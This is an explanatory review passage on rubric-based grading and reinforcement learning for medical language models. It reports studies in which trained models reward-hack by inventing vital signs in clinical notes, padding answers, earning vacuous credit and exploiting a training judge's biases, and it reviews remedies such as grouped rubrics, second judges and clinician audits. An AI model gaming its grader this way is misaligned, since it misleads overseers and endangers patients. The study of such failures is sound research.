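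Yes-or-no verdicts also lose partial credit. Suppose a criterion worth 6 points requires an answer to mention "at least one of" three warning signs. An answer that mentions one gets all 6 points. If the criterion requires "all of" them, the same answer gets nothing. Splitting either criterion into three, one for each sign and worth 2 points each, would give that answer 2 points.

Dixit and Hosseini split every such criterion and graded the same answers again. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered six models' scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 1.3 to 2.7. The order of the models stayed the same. The original wording may be what the physicians intended, since one good warning sign can be enough to send a patient to hospital. But a model's score on such a test depends partly on how the requirements are grouped, much as a Likert average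 depends on the distance between a 3 and a 4.

One way to address both problems is to show the judge the specific criteria and still ask about the whole text. Implicit aggregation does this in a single call, but the score is harder to trace. A team that wants separate verdicts could keep them and add one general question, such as whether the text contains anything false or dangerous that the checklist doesn't mention. This takes one more call per answer, and the reply can serve as a safety gate, so that good results on the other criteria can't offset a failure.

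## What do models learn when they are trained against a rubric score?

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality the reward was meant to measure. Training reinforces whatever the judge overrates, so this can happen without any intent to cheat.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write visit notes for the ACI-Bench conversations and trained it with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse texts. A larger Qwen model judged how complete the notes were. Its rubric gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, but the judge also gave high scores to notes with plausible vital signs that nobody had mentioned.

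The share of notes containing three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after 128 training updates. The completeness score also rose, but the notes' acceptability, as rated by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened even though another model had revised the judge's rubric before training, using eight notes that GPT-5.6 Terra had scored.

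### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A model can gain undeserved reward because the judge misapplies the rubric, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures these two causes separately. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts, using checklist scores as the reward.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for judge errors in the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% at the end. With gpt-oss-120b, a better judge, they rejected 15% to 21%, and the share did not trend upward. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole,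 inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of a specific claim.

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. The three stronger models compared answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. When they had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, their ratings changed as follows:

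| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The average of completeness and correctness rose slightly here, so a composite of the two would have shown an improvement. MedHELM's three dimensions don't include relevance or conciseness.

The likely reason is that the checklists mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalized unwanted content or required the judge to check the truth of a claim carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The team notes that this correlation doesn't prove the cause.

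### What each dimension encourages

These studies trained models against checklists or a completeness score, not against the three Likert ratings together. Their results still suggest what each rating would encourage models to do.

A completeness rating encourages long answers and lists, as checklists like HealthBench's can. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical model trained with rubrics, describes the same tendency to "cover everything", which makes answers repetitive and slower to read. The invented vital signs are a more dangerous result of this tendency. An accuracy rating might have penalized them, but only if the judge had checked each figure against the conversation.

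Rewarding clarity encourages models to add formatting, because headings and bullet points are easy for a judge to recognize. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that long, heavily formatted answers can satisfy style criteria. Since most clinical texts already get a 5 for clarity, small differences in layout may be all that is left to reward. The evidence is weaker for clarity than for accuracy or completeness, because none of these studies trained a model on a clarity rating.

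Rewarding accuracy encourages models to write safe generalities. It is hard to find an error in "treatment depends on the individual", but a patient can't do much with it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

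They call this vacuous credit. To measure it, they had GPT-5.5 delete everything a criterion required from 1,000 answers that had received credit for it. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Removing the required content therefore lowered the rates by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points, though some of the remaining credit may be deserved if GPT-5.5 missed part of that content.

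### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is the most detailed medical study of the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical questions from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated checklists, most with 20 to 30 criteria. Training lasted 300 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, checked each answer against every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The researchers ran each method three times.

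They tested the models on HealthBench in two ways:

- **Coverage** is the score on the criteria written for each particular conversation. These resemble the training checklists.
- **Appropriateness** is the score on HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, known as consensus criteria, which the team kept out of training. One asks whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Physicians wrote both sets of HealthBench criteria, so the difference lies in what they ask for. The results for Qwen3-4B under two judges were:

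| Judge | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 (+5.5) | 54.1 → 26.0 (−28.1) |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 (+17.7) | 78.0 → 69.8 (−8.2) |

Coverage rose and appropriateness fell in both judges' scores, but the training looked far more successful in the scores from Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training judge. On the consensus criteria, Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek rejected 27.5% of the untrained model's results. After training, this share rose to between 44% and 46%. The model had apparently learned to write answers that suited judges from the training judge's family.

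The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation. One criterion requires a referral that isn't lost in a long text, and the other requires the answer to ask for missing details or give advice for the likely situations.

A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek (rank correlation 0.84), and both put the untrained model first and the ordinary rubric-trained model last. But GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness, while DeepSeek gave it 54.1. Whether that model meets a pass mark of 50 therefore depends on the choice of judge.

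No clinicians read the trained models' answers. On OpenAI's collection of physician verdicts, DeepSeek's macro F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. That makes DeepSeek a reasonable substitute for a physician, but it is less certain that the loss was 28 points than that there was a loss.

### Grouping criteria into clinical protocols

The team blames the reward's adding up of separate criteria, because an answer can miss the decisive advice and regain the points with easy extras. Before training the model, they checked this by editing its answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

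Their remedy, ProRubric, works in three steps:

1. Before training, a model sorts the checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of care.
2. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care.
3. During training, the judge gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its requirements and the failure clause doesn't apply.

Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, a checklist of 32 criteria became four groups:

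| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear explanation | 20 |

The reward still adds up the groups, so an answer that fails to recommend urgent care but satisfies the other three groups would score 174/233, or 0.75. ProRubric stops easy points in the same group from making up for a missed decision, but points from other groups still can.

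The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with DeepSeek as the judge:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, reweighted by importance | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Separate criteria, plus one about relevance and scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
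| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus the relevance criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the ordinary method without reducing coverage, and by 16.3 points with Qwen3-8B. But implicit aggregation, which gives the whole checklist a single rating, did equally well on the small model and slightly better on the larger one (47.6 against 45.8). Gunjal and colleagues had also found that this form of reward worked best. The results are therefore stronger evidence against adding up separate verdicts than for using clinical protocols.

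It is also unclear how much the rewriting helps. DeepSeek both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the results. GPT-5.6-luna gave ProRubric a lower score for appropriateness (20.3) than the original criteria arranged in groups (22.4). However, using a different model to write the groups changed DeepSeek's score by less than two points.

ProRubric fell short in several other comparisons:

- **The untrained model** was still well ahead on appropriateness. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.
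- **Imitating good answers,** with no reward at all, reached 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same coverage as ProRubric. It did lower the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.
- **ResearchQA,** a test of research questions that rewards broad coverage, favoured the ordinary method by 1.8 points on the small model and 0.9 on the larger one.

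On the small model, ProRubric beat the ordinary method by an average of only 1.3 points across seven medical and general benchmarks (interval 0.2 to 2.4).

### MetaRubric

Fan and Yoon try to prevent vacuous credit directly. For each criterion, their judge gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Satisfaction:** does the answer fulfil the requirement?
- **Coverage:** does it contain the required information or action?
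- **Support:** do the answer and the permitted evidence back this up?

Only the lowest of the three counts. Here is an invented answer to the stent question, with three criteria of equal weight:

| Criterion | Satisfaction | Coverage | Support | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where the patient lives | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Says that schedules vary by region | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gives a usual interval between check-ups | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

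The satisfaction scores average 0.93, but the lowest scores average only 0.53. The program then calculates:

rubric reward = min(average of the lowest scores, S) × (1 + Q) / 2

S rates how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, including claims that no criterion mentions. Q is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. If S is 0.5 and Q is 0.6, the cap lowers the reward from 0.53 to 0.50, and the quality factor then lowers it to 0.40. The quality factor can't fall below one half, so even a badly padded answer keeps at least half of its reward.

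MetaRubric also tests whether the trained model's answer contains the facts, by having a small model try to answer multiple-choice questions using only that answer. The rubric itself changes during training. A program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that answers often fail, and a model rewrites ambiguous criteria. A rewrite takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference verdicts and keeps the criterion's original meaning.

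The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. HealthBench-Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, scored here on accuracy only. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

| Model and test | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
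| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO in all 21 comparisons and came first among the training methods in 19. The paper highlights a gain of up to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, but the gain over Dr. GRPO on that test is only 0.4 to 1.8 points. PubMedQA's test set has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and each model had only one training run.

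The evidence checks account for only part of the gain. Removing them lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, while keeping the rubric fixed during training lowered it by 3.2. Checking for evidence seems worthwhile, but these results don't show that clinicians would prefer the answers.

### A second judge and separate criteria

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate the model with a different judge from the one used in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to held-out prompts every 20 steps. A widening gap between the two scores suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge's errors.

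When a judge has many biases, it is hard to know which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when the exploitation begins. Researchers can use this setup to test detection methods before relying on them in a real training run.

A second judge that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. The three strong models preferred the trained answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the training rubric, but they reversed their preference without it. The second evaluation therefore needs to use different criteria or no rubric.

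Physicians' criteria served this purpose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, revealing a loss that the coverage score missed. It matters that the team kept these criteria out of training. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the reward rose, but three stronger judges gave lower scores on held-out conversations. Repeatedly choosing models by their results on held-out criteria would also gradually weaken this safeguard.

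### Length limits and early stopping

Length limits make answers shorter without fixing the underlying problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum length during training, and answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. *Baichuan-M2* rewards brevity only when overall quality is already satisfactory, and only for the better answers, so a short but poor answer gains nothing. This should save readers time, but it can't add advice that an answer lacks.

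Early stopping works better against judge errors than against gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model trained with GPT-4o mini reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising during the decline, so it didn't show when to stop.

The team found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap is smallest when the model already writes as the rubric requires. It closely tracked the stronger judges' rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best point within 100 training steps of theirs. But those judges used the training rubric too, so the signal can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

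Stopping training early may also come too late. In repeated runs for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but it did so by preventing most of the learning, and coverage rose by only 1.8 points.

### Audits by clinicians

Clinicians can look for faults that no rubric mentions, but they have to read texts that contain them. If 1.6% of an untrained model's notes contain several invented vital signs, a random sample of eight notes has only a 12% chance of including such a note. This probably explains why revising the rubric with eight typical notes didn't help Dandapanthula and colleagues.

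They instead began by training a trial model against the original judge. They sampled notes from it, favouring less probable ones, and used eight of them to revise the rubric. They then trained the original model again with the revised judge. Only 1.0% of its notes had three or more invented vital signs. Acceptability was 0.658, compared with 0.563 when the revision used typical notes. The untrained model's acceptability was already 0.651, so the method prevented damage more than it improved the notes.

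GPT-5.6 Terra scored the notes in place of physicians, so the study doesn't show how well physicians would score them. They would face the same sampling problem, though. A physician would have to read 186 of the untrained model's notes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one with several invented vital signs, because only 1.6% of those notes had them. After training, the rate was 19.8%, and 14 notes would be enough.
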